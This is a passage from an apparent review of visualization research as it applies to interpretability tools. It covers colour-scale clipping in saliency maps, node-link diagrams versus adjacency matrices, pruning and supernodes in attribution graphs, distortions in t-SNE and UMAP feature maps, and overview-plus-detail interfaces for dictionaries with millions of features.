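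People accepted more versions when the overlap was greater. For each 0.2 rise in overlap, they accepted about 0.9 more masks, 1.7 more contour maps or 1.6 more heatmaps (slopes of 4.36, 8.53 and 7.96). The difference between contours and heatmaps wasn't significant, though people found contours more mentally demanding.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people use the extra detail in contours and heatmaps to discount regions of low importance. People can't do this with a mask because it shows every region above the cut-off the same way. However, the slopes measure how many versions people accepted, not how many they judged correctly. Nine masks with widely spaced cut-offs look very different from one another, so perhaps only a few could fit the object. This would make the slope for masks shallower even if people read them well.

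People also accepted more of the nine versions when a map overestimated the object (3.59 on average) than when it underestimated it (2.41). For an object that covers 100 pixels, one map might highlight 400 pixels, including 80 on the object, and another might highlight 25, including 20 on the object. Both have an overlap of 0.19, but people tended to accept more versions of maps like the larger one. This preference for overestimates was stronger with contours and heatmaps than with masks.

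People may not be as lenient as this suggests. Two of the three criteria in their instructions rewarded covering the object or its most characteristic parts, and only one penalized highlighting the background. People could also choose a higher cut-off that shrank an overly large map to fit the object, and they tended to prefer higher cut-offs for these maps. Still, any leniency would matter for interpretability. If a classifier recognizes boats partly by the water around them, its map will spread beyond the boat, and a viewer who is satisfied that the boat is covered could miss the classifier's reliance on the water.

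Whether a map is blurred or rainbow-coloured seems to matter less, at least when people only need a rough idea of which parts of an image a model used. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked 631 people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. Bayesian Teaching means choosing the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion. Some participants saw a rainbow overlay, others saw the image with its unimportant parts blurred, and the rest saw no map.

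The blurring and rainbow maps did not differ significantly. Both raised the odds of a correct prediction by about 54% when the classifier was wrong. When it was right, blurring lowered the odds by about 39% and the rainbow by about 46%. Participants did not have to read values from the map, so the result neither supports nor undermines the usual objection to rainbow scales.

### Colour-scale limits and clipping

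Before software can colour a score, someone has to decide which values get the palest and darkest shades. If the limits are *lo* and *hi*, a score *v* gets a shade of

(v − lo) / (hi − lo)

Clipping the scale leaves tokens that score below *lo* blank and gives tokens that score above *hi* full colour. The table shows how three choices of limits would shade four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0.

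| Limits | Score 0.1 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With the widest limits, only one token seems to matter. With the narrowest, two tokens seem equally important and the others irrelevant, although one of the two had five times the other's score. In the experiment with photographs, Zhao and colleagues found that a heatmap's lower limit influenced people's judgements more than its upper limit.

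Clipping is hard to avoid with images because a few pixels often have extremely high scores. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, describe a picture that a network classified as a fireboat. Without clipping, only about the 500 highest-scoring pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total attribution. To see 75% of the total, viewers would need to see pixels that score as low as a twenty-fifth of the maximum. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, such a pixel has a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile raised it to about 50, which is visible, but it also made the top 1% of pixels all look the same. *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends the same percentile and warns that maps may otherwise look almost entirely black.

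Users don't always prefer maps that show more of the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare clipped and unclipped maps for 87 retinal images. This time they clipped scores at the 95th percentile and blanked those below the 30th. The doctors preferred the unclipped maps by about two to one. They said the unclipped maps missed important features more often, but the clipped maps highlighted irrelevant features more often.

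The doctors judged whether the maps matched their own idea of what was relevant, which isn't always what an interpretability researcher wants to know. In one image, the clipped map highlighted a notch unrelated to eye disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the network may have learned to associate certain cameras with certain diagnoses. A doctor might reasonably call that highlight irrelevant, but it could be the most useful part of the map for someone checking the network.

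Default settings make some of these choices without the user noticing. By default, Captum, Meta's library for calculating and displaying attributions, gives full colour to the strongest pixels that together hold 2% of an image's total attribution. This can affect far fewer pixels than clipping the top 1%, which would give full colour to 10,000 pixels in a million-pixel image. On a map like the fireboat's, where 500 pixels hold 7.7% of the total attribution, Captum's default would give full colour to at most about 130 pixels. Most of the others would probably stay too dark or pale to see.

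By default, the image function also does not show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, and it rescales every image separately. A user can add a colour bar, but for a single-sign map it always runs from 0 to 1, even if the original scores in one image were ten times those in another. For text, Captum clips word scores to the range −1 to 1 and leaves any rescaling to the user. It also draws negative scores slightly paler than positive ones of the same size. A score of 0.5 becomes green with 75% lightness, while −0.5 becomes red with 80% lightness.

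Scaling each heatmap separately is sometimes useful, but it makes comparisons between heatmaps unreliable. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) offers both separate and shared maximums for a set of related heatmaps. A separate maximum makes the detail in each component easier to see, but readers need a shared maximum to compare the size of values across components. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) sets the limits for its maps of features in an image network from a whole collection of maps, so that a shade means the same thing throughout the collection.

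### What carries over to feature dashboards

Readers of a feature dashboard see the same kind of highlighted text as participants in the word-rating studies, but they look for what the shaded tokens have in common instead of rating one word. They are also more likely to be researchers than members of the public.

The effects of colour limits certainly carry over, because they follow from how the display converts activations to colours. If a dashboard scales each feature to its own maximum, a feature that peaks at an activation of 2 will look as strong as one that peaks at 50. If it scales each passage separately, weak examples will look like strong ones, and a reader could not tell, for example, that a feature responds only faintly to bridges other than the Golden Gate. All the passages for a feature should therefore use one scale, with its limits printed on the page.

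The word-length effect probably carries over too. It appeared with random scores and with two attribution methods, in two languages, and disappeared when the coloured area no longer depended on the word. It may be weaker on dashboards, because language models often split long words into several tokens, each with its own shade. People probably also judge a token's shade relative to the rest of the passage, although the evidence for this was less consistent.

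Very pale shades need more care on a sparse autoencoder dashboard than on a saliency map. Schuff and colleagues noticed that participants treated a barely visible colour as different in kind from no colour, although the scores were almost the same. In a sparse autoencoder, a weakly active feature really is different from an inactive one. Starting the colour scale at a clearly visible tint could help readers tell them apart.

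Neighbour effects seem likely on dashboards, where pieces of the same word often appear side by side in different shades, but nobody has tested this. Nor has anyone tested whether the greater acceptance of oversized image maps has an equivalent in text. If it does, people might accept a description that covers every shaded token but also many unshaded ones.

We also don't know whether any of these errors change how people describe a feature. Misjudging a few shades would hardly matter for a feature that responds to Arabic script, since almost every shaded token would be Arabic. It could matter more when the strong and weak examples suggest different concepts. To test this, researchers could show people the same passages with ordinary highlights, fixed-size markers or bars, and ask them to describe the feature. They could then measure how well each description predicts the feature's activity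 on new text.

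## How should circuits and relations between features be drawn?

Researchers also want to know how features relate to one another. One feature may influence another by making it more or less active, or two features may be similar because they point in nearly the same direction. Researchers usually draw influence as a graph and similarity as a two-dimensional map.

### Lines between dots, or cells in a grid

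A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. A node-link diagram shows nodes as dots and links as lines. An adjacency matrix gives every node a row and a column, and marks a link in the cell where one node's row meets the other's column.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared node-link diagrams with matrices on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Density, a measure of how many of the possible links exist, ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. People estimated the number of nodes and links, looked for the most connected node, found a node by name, and looked for a link, a shared neighbour or a path between two nodes. Above 20 nodes, the matrix was better for most tasks, but the node-link diagram was better for finding paths.

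*Ecological Validity in Quantitative User Studies* (Okoe and Jianu, 2015) describes the same results as favoring the matrix on all seven tasks when graphs were large and dense. *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014) makes an exception for path finding.

Okoe and Jianu thought the original set-up had favoured the matrix because random graphs have little structure for a node-link diagram to reveal, and because people couldn't drag nodes apart to see where a line ended. They reran two of the tasks with 90 people, using a 100-node graph of book recommendations, a matrix ordered to show the graph's structure, and draggable nodes. This time, people were more accurate with the node-link diagram at checking whether two nodes were linked and whether they shared a neighbour. Okoe and Jianu attribute the earlier result to the fixed nodes, but they changed several things at once. They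 also recommend node-link diagrams for such tasks on graphs of any size and density, which is too much to conclude from one graph.

*Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks* (Ren, Marusich and colleagues, 2019) tested 600 people on two social networks, one with 20 nodes and 19 links and the other with 50 nodes and 71 links. People using node-link diagrams were more accurate than people using matrices and took 19% to 23% less time. Their advantage grew with the number of steps they had to follow and shrank in the larger network. Matrix users were about as fast by the end of the session but had not become more accurate. More matrix users also dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually persistent, and the true gap may be larger.

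*Node-link or Adjacency Matrices* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2019) tested two larger networks with 864 people. One linked 258 cooking ingredients, with about four links per node, and the other linked 332 airports, with about six. People using node-link diagrams were more accurate on all three tasks that involved longer paths. People using matrices were better at finding shared neighbours and more accurate on two of four tasks about groups. In a matrix, two nodes' shared neighbours are the columns where both nodes' rows have a mark, so people can search for them systematically.

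Studies disagree on whether a matrix or a node-link diagram is better for finding shared neighbours. The matrix was better for Ghoniem and colleagues' large, dense random graphs and for the networks of 258 and 332 nodes, but the node-link diagram was better for the 100-node book graph and the two social networks. Size alone can't explain this, because the largest random graphs had 100 nodes, as many as the book graph. The studies also differed in their data, matrix order and highlighting.

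*Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) compared node-link diagrams and matrices with a two-column layout, which lists every node on the left and again on the right and draws each link as a line between the columns. In the study, 150 people did tasks about the overall shape of a graph, each using still images of only one of the three layouts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

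| Task | Nodes | Node-link | Matrix | Two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a graph to one of four types | 500 | 54% | 92% | 86% |
| Count the clusters | 500 | 81% | 77% | 66% |
| Say which of two graphs has more links | 500 | 88% | 90% | 76% |
| Say whether a node has more incoming or outgoing links | 50 | 72% | 80% | 81% |

Node-link diagrams and matrices did not differ significantly for counting clusters or comparing numbers of links, so a matrix is not always better for seeing clusters. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that people find clusters in a sparse graph by how close together the nodes are, which a matrix can't show.

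### The same 20 nodes drawn twice

The invented graph below has five layers of four nodes each, from the input tokens A1–A4 at the bottom to the candidate outputs E1–E4 at the top. All 24 links run upwards.

```
E1  E2  E3  E4
|\  |   |   |
| \ |   |   |
|  \|   |   |
D1  D2  D3  D4
|   |  /|\ /|
|   | / | X |
|   |/  |/ \|
C1  C2  C3  C4
|  /|   |\ /|
| / |   | X |
|/  |   |/ \|
B1  B2  B3  B4
|\  |   |   |
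| \ |   |   |
|  \|   |   |
A1  A2  A3  A4
```

The matrix shows the same links, with source nodes as rows and target nodes as columns. It omits columns for the A nodes, which have no incoming links, and rows for the E nodes, which have no outgoing links.

```
     B1 B2 B3 B4 C1 C2 C3 C4 D1 D2 D3 D4 E1 E2 E3 E4
A1    #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
A2    #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
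A3    .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
A4    .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
B1    .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
B2    .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
B3    .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
B4    .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
C1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
C2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
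C3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .
C4    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .
D1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
D2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .
D3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .
D4    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
```

To check whether token A1 can affect output E3, a researcher using the diagram can follow the lines from A1 through B1, C2 and D3 to E3. With the matrix, the researcher has to find row A1, read the column label B1, go to row B1, and choose between C1 and C2. They then repeat this for two more layers, remembering which branches they haven't tried.

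The matrix makes other things easier to see. Two solid squares show that B3 and B4 feed both C3 and C4, which in turn feed both D3 and D4. Column D3 has three marks, more than any other column, so D3 has the most inputs. Each cell also has room for a signed number. But the squares are visible only because of the order of the nodes. Swapping C2 and C4 would break up the squares without changing the graph.

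### Attention patterns and attribution graphs

A matrix usually suits an attention head. With 30 tokens, a head has 465 weights, which would be hard to follow if drawn as lines. If every token attends to the one before it, the matrix shows a diagonal, and if every token attends to the first one, it shows a stripe down one side. The text also fixes the order of the rows and columns, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

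The matrix is harder to read when someone wants to find where one particular token attends. Okoe and colleagues asked people to select the neighbours of a highlighted node, and noticed that accuracy was 79% for a row near the column labels but 50% for one at the bottom. Highlighting the row and column under the pointer might help. The HeadVis tool avoids the problem by using running text to show the links of one token at a time.

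Following influence through an attribution graph is a path task, so a node-link diagram suits it, but only for a small part of the graph. A pruned graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges has about 67 edges per node, twice as many as the densest graphs that Abdelaal and colleagues tested. Many edges also skip layers, so their lines pass behind nodes they don't connect. Ameisen and colleagues let readers build a smaller diagram from nodes they select in the full graph, which brings it closer to the sizes at which node-link diagrams did better in experiments.

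A matrix would be a useful second view for finding features that share many inputs. Designers can also draw paths on the matrix. *Path Visualization for Adjacency Matrices* (2007) draws them in the style of a metro map. Sansen, Bourqui and colleagues (2015) tested ways of drawing links inside the grid and found that these links tended to help people find paths. None of these experiments used attribution graphs, where nodes have fixed layers and edges have signs and very unequal weights.

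### What pruning leaves out

Software has to remove most of an attribution graph before anyone can draw it. A common method ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the strongest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, such as 80%.

The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes. If 10 nodes each carry 8% of the influence on an output and 100 others each carry 0.2%, a threshold of 80% keeps the 10 strong nodes. If 100 nodes each carry 1%, the same threshold keeps 80. A limit of 10 nodes would make both graphs look equally simple, but one would show 80% of the influence and the other 10%.

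This happens with real models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. At the same 80% threshold, pruning left a median of 310 nodes for targets in the image stream and 493 for targets in the text stream, where influence is more evenly spread. Graph size also depends on the threshold. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a threshold of 0.4 kept 40 to 80 features and one of 0.7 kept about 585.

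Pruning can also make a graph look more complete than it is. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) first removes weak edges, then removes everything that no longer has a path to the prediction. Every remaining node therefore seems to contribute, and the reader sees no dead ends that would suggest something is missing. The omitted influence could be scattered noise or a mechanism that works through many weak features.

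How much pruning is acceptable depends on what the reader wants explained. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce a language model's most likely next words, but not the rest of its output distribution. A heavily pruned graph may therefore explain the top answer but little about the unlikely ones.

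In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw, the edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active, so a display can calculate the net input from the edges it hides. Suppose a feature's total input is 8, and the display shows edges of +5 and +4 but hides positive edges totaling +3 and negative edges totaling −4. The hidden edges sum to only −1, although the hidden suppression is as strong as one of the visible edges. Each node should therefore show its hidden positive and negative input separately. The page should also give the pruning rule, the number of nodes before and after pruning, and the share of influence retained, and let readers lower the pruning threshold to see whether their explanation still holds.

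The graph leaves out some influence at any threshold. Its error terms have no incoming edges, so readers can't trace a path back through them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) shows a graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' with a replacement score of 0.77, which means that 77% of the influence from prompt to output travels through features without passing through an error term. Printing the score beside the graph lets readers see that the features carry only part of this influence.

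The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph showed almost no influence from "National" on the answer, but they suspect the word mattered mainly by directing attention. A reader who sees no strong line from "National" could easily conclude that the model ignored it, and showing more edges wouldn't correct this. Draye and colleagues still listed the same limitation in 2026, so a display should state it where readers look for missing links.

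### What a supernode hides

Even a pruned graph often contains several features that play nearly the same role. Researchers group them into a supernode, drawn as one box. In the acronym graph, three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for this prompt, and all three fed the same later features, so grouping them removed detail that the reader didn't need.

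Other groups are less uniform. To explain how a model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", Ameisen and colleagues made a supernode called "Michael Jordan and other celebrities". It included features for the name "Michael", for other famous people, and for unrelated concepts that happened to be active. One of its features responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The grouping may be reasonable for this prompt, but someone who reads only the label could think the model has a unit dedicated to Michael Jordan.

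Grouping can also hide opposing effects. If one member of a group raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 4, an arrow that shows their sum has a weight of 1 and looks the same as an arrow from a group whose members have hardly any effect. Ameisen and colleagues prefer groups whose members push later nodes in the same direction, which reduces this problem. A display could also show the positive and negative totals and let the reader expand the group to see its members.

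A large box in a circuit diagram may contain parts that don't contribute to the behaviour being explained. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that many neurons inside components that coarser methods had judged important were irrelevant. The paper studied network components rather than supernodes, but readers could make the same mistake with a supernode if they assume that every member matters because the group does.

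Ameisen and colleagues usually grouped features by hand because no automatic clustering method they tried gave all the groupings they needed. Language models can now also propose groups. A grouping is a hypothesis that researchers can test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features into supernodes by a fixed rule, then changes those features to see whether the model switches from one answer to another. For comparison, it also changes the same number of random features from the same layers, and high-influence features chosen without regard to the groups. If changing those high-influence features worked equally well, the groups' labels would add little to the explanation.

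Researchers can test the paths in the same way. In the basketball graph, the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups appeared to affect the answer by separate routes. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the routes are separate.

### Maps of similar features

Researchers can map the similarity between all the features in a dictionary at once because similarity, unlike a graph of influence, doesn't depend on a particular prompt. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

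No flat map can preserve all these relations. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, 2,000 features can all be at right angles, and therefore equally far apart. On a page, at most three points can be equally far apart. If four features are drawn as a square with sides of 1, the diagonals are about 1.41, so the two diagonal pairs look less similar than the other four pairs, although all six are equally similar.

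The popular algorithms t-SNE and UMAP deal with this by giving priority to near neighbours. First, t-SNE converts the distance d between features i and j into a weight that is large only for close neighbours:

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²)

It sets the scale σᵢ separately for each feature, so that every feature has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, and averages the weights in the two directions. Next, it gives each pair of points on the map a weight based on their distance r:

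q ∝ 1 / (1 + rᵢⱼ²)

It then moves the points to bring the two sets of weights closer together, by reducing the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs. UMAP is similar. It links each feature to its nearest neighbours, with distances rescaled for each neighbourhood, then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes other pairs apart.

These steps explain why readers should distrust large distances. If two features are far apart, p is almost zero and so is their term in the sum. The algorithm keeps them from looking like neighbours but does little to place them at the right distance. A cluster may therefore appear twice as far from one cluster as from another without being half as similar to it.

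Cluster sizes can mislead because the map scales distances separately in each neighbourhood. If the features in one group are 1 unit from their neighbours and those in another are 10 units from theirs, this scaling makes the spacing look much the same, so the two groups can cover similar areas on the map.

UMAP can also distort the distances between near neighbours. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called SAE Semantic Explorer and uses it on about 65,000 features from each layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one example, two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted their closeness. The tool partly compensates by highlighting a feature's three nearest features when the user clicks on that feature.

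It also shows the features as a ball mapper graph. The algorithm draws balls of a fixed radius around selected features until every feature is inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. The music features appear in the same node. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters of everyday concepts, while the ball mapper graph showed several smaller ones.

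The graph has its own distortions. Increasing the radius of the balls merges groups and decreasing it splits them, so the number of clusters depends partly on this setting. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features. Readers can also infer too much from paths. Yan and colleagues follow one from computer science to mathematics, but the features at the ends of a path can be much less similar than neighbouring ones. If three directions lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.77, while the first and last have a cosine of only 0.17. These paths also look like those in an attribution graph, but they don't show that one feature influences another.

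Both views show only some features. The user chooses a list of concepts, and the tool retrieves features whose automatically written descriptions resemble those concepts. A feature with a poor description may be missing, so an empty area of the map doesn't prove that the model lacks a concept.

Yan and colleagues support their design with examples they found themselves rather than a test with other readers. The examples show that UMAP can misplace features, but not how often this leads people to false conclusions. A study by Okoe and colleagues gives some reason to expect that it would. When people had only enough time to guess how far apart two nodes were in a network, they did better with a node-link diagram than with a matrix, probably because they used distance on the screen as a clue. That habit misleads people when the layout doesn't reflect the data. Researchers could test whether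 this happens with feature maps by asking people which of two pairs of features is more similar and checking the answers against the cosines.

Until then, a map is best used for finding features to inspect. To judge how similar features are, readers need the original similarities. A list of a feature's nearest neighbours, with the cosines drawn as bars on a common baseline, would let them compare the values. For a few dozen features, a matrix of cosines would show every pair without projecting the features into two dimensions.

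## Does an overview help when a model has millions of features?

A feature map gives readers a place to start, but a feature dictionary can have more features than a screen can show. *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gives the standard advice for large collections: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". For a feature dictionary, this would mean looking at a map of all the features, zooming in on one region, filtering out irrelevant features, and clicking on one of the rest to open its dashboard.

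This advice was a guideline, not an experimental result. Shneiderman printed the sentence ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered the principle, and called it only a starting point. The projects show that an experienced designer kept finding overviews useful, but they don't show how people would have done without them. The experiments he reports are about filtering. In one, 18 chemistry students worked faster and made fewer errors when they filtered the table of elements with on-screen controls than when they filled in a form.

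He also gave an exception, in which a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not where the city is may find it faster in an alphabetical list than on a map. An overview may help people browse for unexpected patterns but not look for a known item.

### Three ways to show detail and context

*A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008) sorts interfaces by how they separate a close-up from its surroundings. Each method takes mental effort to use.

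An overview-plus-detail display shows the whole dataset and a close-up of one part in separate views, like an online map with a small inset of the whole region. The reader has to keep shifting attention between the two views and work out how they correspond. The overview also takes up space that the close-up could use.

Zooming shows the close-up and the wider view in the same space at different times. The reader must remember one while looking at the other, and reorient after each change of scale. Animating the change helps people form a mental picture of the layout, although Cockburn and colleagues found no evidence that it makes them faster.

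A focus-plus-context display enlarges one part in place and keeps the rest visible around it. A common version is the fisheye lens, which magnifies whatever is under the pointer and compresses the area around it. The reader doesn't have to switch views, but the lens distorts distances and sizes, and items can shift as the pointer approaches them. This is a serious drawback for feature maps, whose layouts already distort distances.

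### Adding an overview to a map that zooms

Most modern maps can zoom, so designers usually have to decide whether to add an overview to a zoomable map. *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces* (Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant, 2002) tested this with 32 people, using maps of Washington state and Montana. Each person answered ten questions about each map. They could magnify both maps up to 20 times, but only one had an overview in the corner. Half the questions named the places to find, and the others asked people to scan an area, for example to find the two biggest lakes.

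| Map | Average time without overview | Average time with overview |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 68.8 s | 84.2 s |
| Montana | 107.8 s | 105.9 s |

With the Washington map, people took 22% longer when they had the overview. With the Montana map, the difference was not significant. The overview didn't affect accuracy on either map, but 26 of the 32 people preferred having it. Many said it helped them navigate or keep track of where they were.

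The labels may explain why the maps gave different results. The Washington map showed county names when zoomed out, then added city names at 5 times magnification and landmarks at 10. The Montana map's labels all became readable at 7 times. Hornbæk and colleagues suspect that Washington's county names guided people well enough to make the overview redundant. They can't be sure, because the maps also showed different places, and they would have needed four maps to separate the two explanations.

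People took 20% longer on questions where they clicked or dragged in the overview than on questions where they didn't. Switching between views may have slowed them down, but they may also have turned to the overview when a question was hard. The overview was also awkward to use, because at full magnification the box that marked the reader's position was only 13 by 10 pixels.

Earlier experiments had found that overviews made people faster. In one, people browsed population data 30% to 80% faster with an overview linked to the detail view than with the detail view alone. Hornbæk and colleagues point out that people without an overview in those experiments had to use scrollbars, which are a much worse substitute for an overview than zooming out.

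### Point clouds and matrices

*Embodied Navigation in Immersive Abstract Data Visualization* (Yang, Cordeil and colleagues, 2020) used data that looked more like a feature map. Twenty people in virtual reality headsets explored three-dimensional scatterplots of 5,000 points, which t-SNE had arranged from images of handwritten digits. One plot was two metres wide, and people walked or teleported through it. The other started at 60 centimetres wide, and people could enlarge it with their hands. The researchers tested each with and without a miniature overview. People judged which of two coloured pairs of points was further apart, or which of three coloured groups had the most points.

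In the room-sized plot, the overview made people more accurate at comparing pairs whose points were close together, but slower at comparing the sizes of groups. In the zoomable plot, the overview did not improve accuracy, and it made people slower at comparing pairs whose points were far apart. They spent only about 10% of their time looking at the overview, and the zoomable plot was already an overview when it was small.

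The researchers attribute navigation time to four factors: finding where to go, getting there, the number of trips, and making sense of the new view after each move. They say an overview reduces the time spent finding where to go but increases the time spent making sense of each new view. This explanation is plausible, but it still needs a separate test because they ranked the designs on each factor after seeing the results, partly by judgement.

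*The Pattern is in the Details* (Yang, Nobre and colleagues, 2022) compared all three methods on matrices of 50 by 50 and 100 by 100 cells. Each cell had a shade of grey and showed a small line chart only when enlarged. The 45 participants did three tasks. In the first, they located a marked cell and identified the pattern in its chart. In the second, they searched a marked region of 49 cells for the highest value. In the third, they used one cell's chart to choose a date, then found the largest dark cluster in the whole matrix on that date.

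| Task | Zooming | Fisheye lens | Overview-plus-detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate one cell and read its chart | 12.1 s | 13.8 s | 17.4 s |
| Search a region for the highest value | 14.5 s | 23.0 s | 26.3 s |
| Relate one cell to the whole matrix | 16.5 s | 18.4 s | 15.8 s |

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the methods. Overview-plus-detail was the slowest for locating and searching, although its difference from the fisheye lens in locating narrowly missed significance. When people had to put a detail in context, it was significantly faster than the fisheye lens but not significantly faster than zooming. People who zoomed in to read the chart had to zoom out again to find the cluster, while those with two views could just look at the other view.

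The search result is better evidence about the amount of visible detail than about overviews. The zoomable matrix could show about 100 charts at once, enough for the whole search region. The other two designs showed nine, so people had to view at least nine positions to cover the region's 49 cells. A larger detail view would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Why the experiments disagree

Cockburn and colleagues concluded that the research gave designers no clear guidelines, and later experiments haven't identified one best method either. In one experiment that Cockburn and colleagues review, people searched nine rectangles for the one with rounded corners. They were fastest with an overview combined with zooming and slowest with zooming alone, the reverse of the result in the matrix search.

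How much a reader has to remember seems to explain some of the disagreement. Another experiment in the review found that zooming worked better when a task required little visual memory, and an overview with several close-ups worked better when it required a lot. Opening one feature takes little memory, but comparing features from distant parts of a map takes more, which is another reason to show them side by side.

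The best method also depends on whether speed or understanding matters more. When people read scientific documents, they were fastest with a fisheye view and slowest with an overview, but they understood the text best with the overview. Interpretability researchers would usually accept a few extra seconds for a better understanding.

In *Sizing Up Visualizations*, Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2011) had 19 people use city maps on displays of 0.17, 1.5 and 13.8 megapixels. People performed similarly on the medium and large displays, although the researchers had expected the largest to be the fastest. The fisheye lens was relatively harder to use on the smallest display. Overview-plus-detail worked best across the three sizes, especially for comparing items. But its detail view couldn't zoom, so people could see the whole map only in the overview, whereas people in the 2002 experiment could see it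 by zooming out.

Labels probably matter as much as the choice of method. Cockburn and colleagues describe studies of a tree browser that enlarged the centre and squeezed the edges. People did well with it when the visible labels gave strong clues about what lay further along a branch, and badly when they didn't. A feature map has the same weakness. The label "programming languages" helps readers decide whether to zoom in on a region far more than "common words" does.

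### More features than pixels

The datasets in these experiments were small. The state maps had about 1,600 objects each, the scatterplots 5,000 points and the largest matrices 10,000 cells.

Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 features and its map fills a million pixels. Each feature gets

1,000,000 / 16,384 ≈ 61 pixels

which is a square slightly less than 8 pixels wide. This is enough for a coloured dot but not for a label. A 4K screen has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. With ten million features, each would get about 0.83 of a pixel, so the screen couldn't show them all separately even if it showed nothing else.

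The practical limit is lower. In informal tests while designing their matrices, Yang and colleagues found it difficult to interpret the colour of cells smaller than 5 by 5 pixels. Using that as a rough guide, a 4K screen has room for about 330,000 features at 25 pixels each, so ten million would need about 30 screens.

Readers can zoom in to individual features, but they would need to zoom in a lot. If a readable label takes 100 by 20 pixels, labels for ten million features would fill about 2,400 screens. A reader would have to magnify the whole map about 49 times in each direction to read them, since 49² ≈ 2,400. Shneiderman thought that one overview and one detail view could handle factors of 3 to 30, and that anything larger needed intermediate views. Two steps of 7x each would be enough here, but the middle level would need its own labels to guide readers.

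Any overview of ten million features therefore has to aggregate them or show only a sample. Suppose the screen is a grid of 330,000 squares, each representing about 30 features and coloured by how much those features changed between two versions of a model. The table shows the values of three invented squares under two aggregation rules.

| Features in the square | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
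| One scores 100 and 29 score 1 | 4.3 | 100 |
| All 30 score 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All 30 score 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the colour shows the average, the first two squares look the same, and the reader can't see that one feature changed a lot. If it shows the maximum, that feature stands out, but its square looks the same as one in which every feature changed. If readers could switch between the two rules, they could tell all three squares apart, provided they thought to switch.

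A random sample has the opposite strengths. Every dot stands for a real feature with its own value, but a sample of 330,000 leaves out about 97% of the dictionary. A group of 1,000 related features would still appear as about 33 dots. A group of 20 would have roughly an even chance of not appearing at all:

(1 − 0.033)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

Both methods preserve large groups fairly well. To preserve a rare feature, the designer has to choose a summary that keeps it, which requires some idea in advance of what would be interesting.

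### Starting from one feature

In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (2009), van Ham and Perer proposed skipping the overview. They argued that many users of large graphs don't care about the overall structure. A fraud analyst, for example, wants to know what is connected to one suspicious bank account. The complete graph may also be too large to send to the user's computer or to draw legibly.

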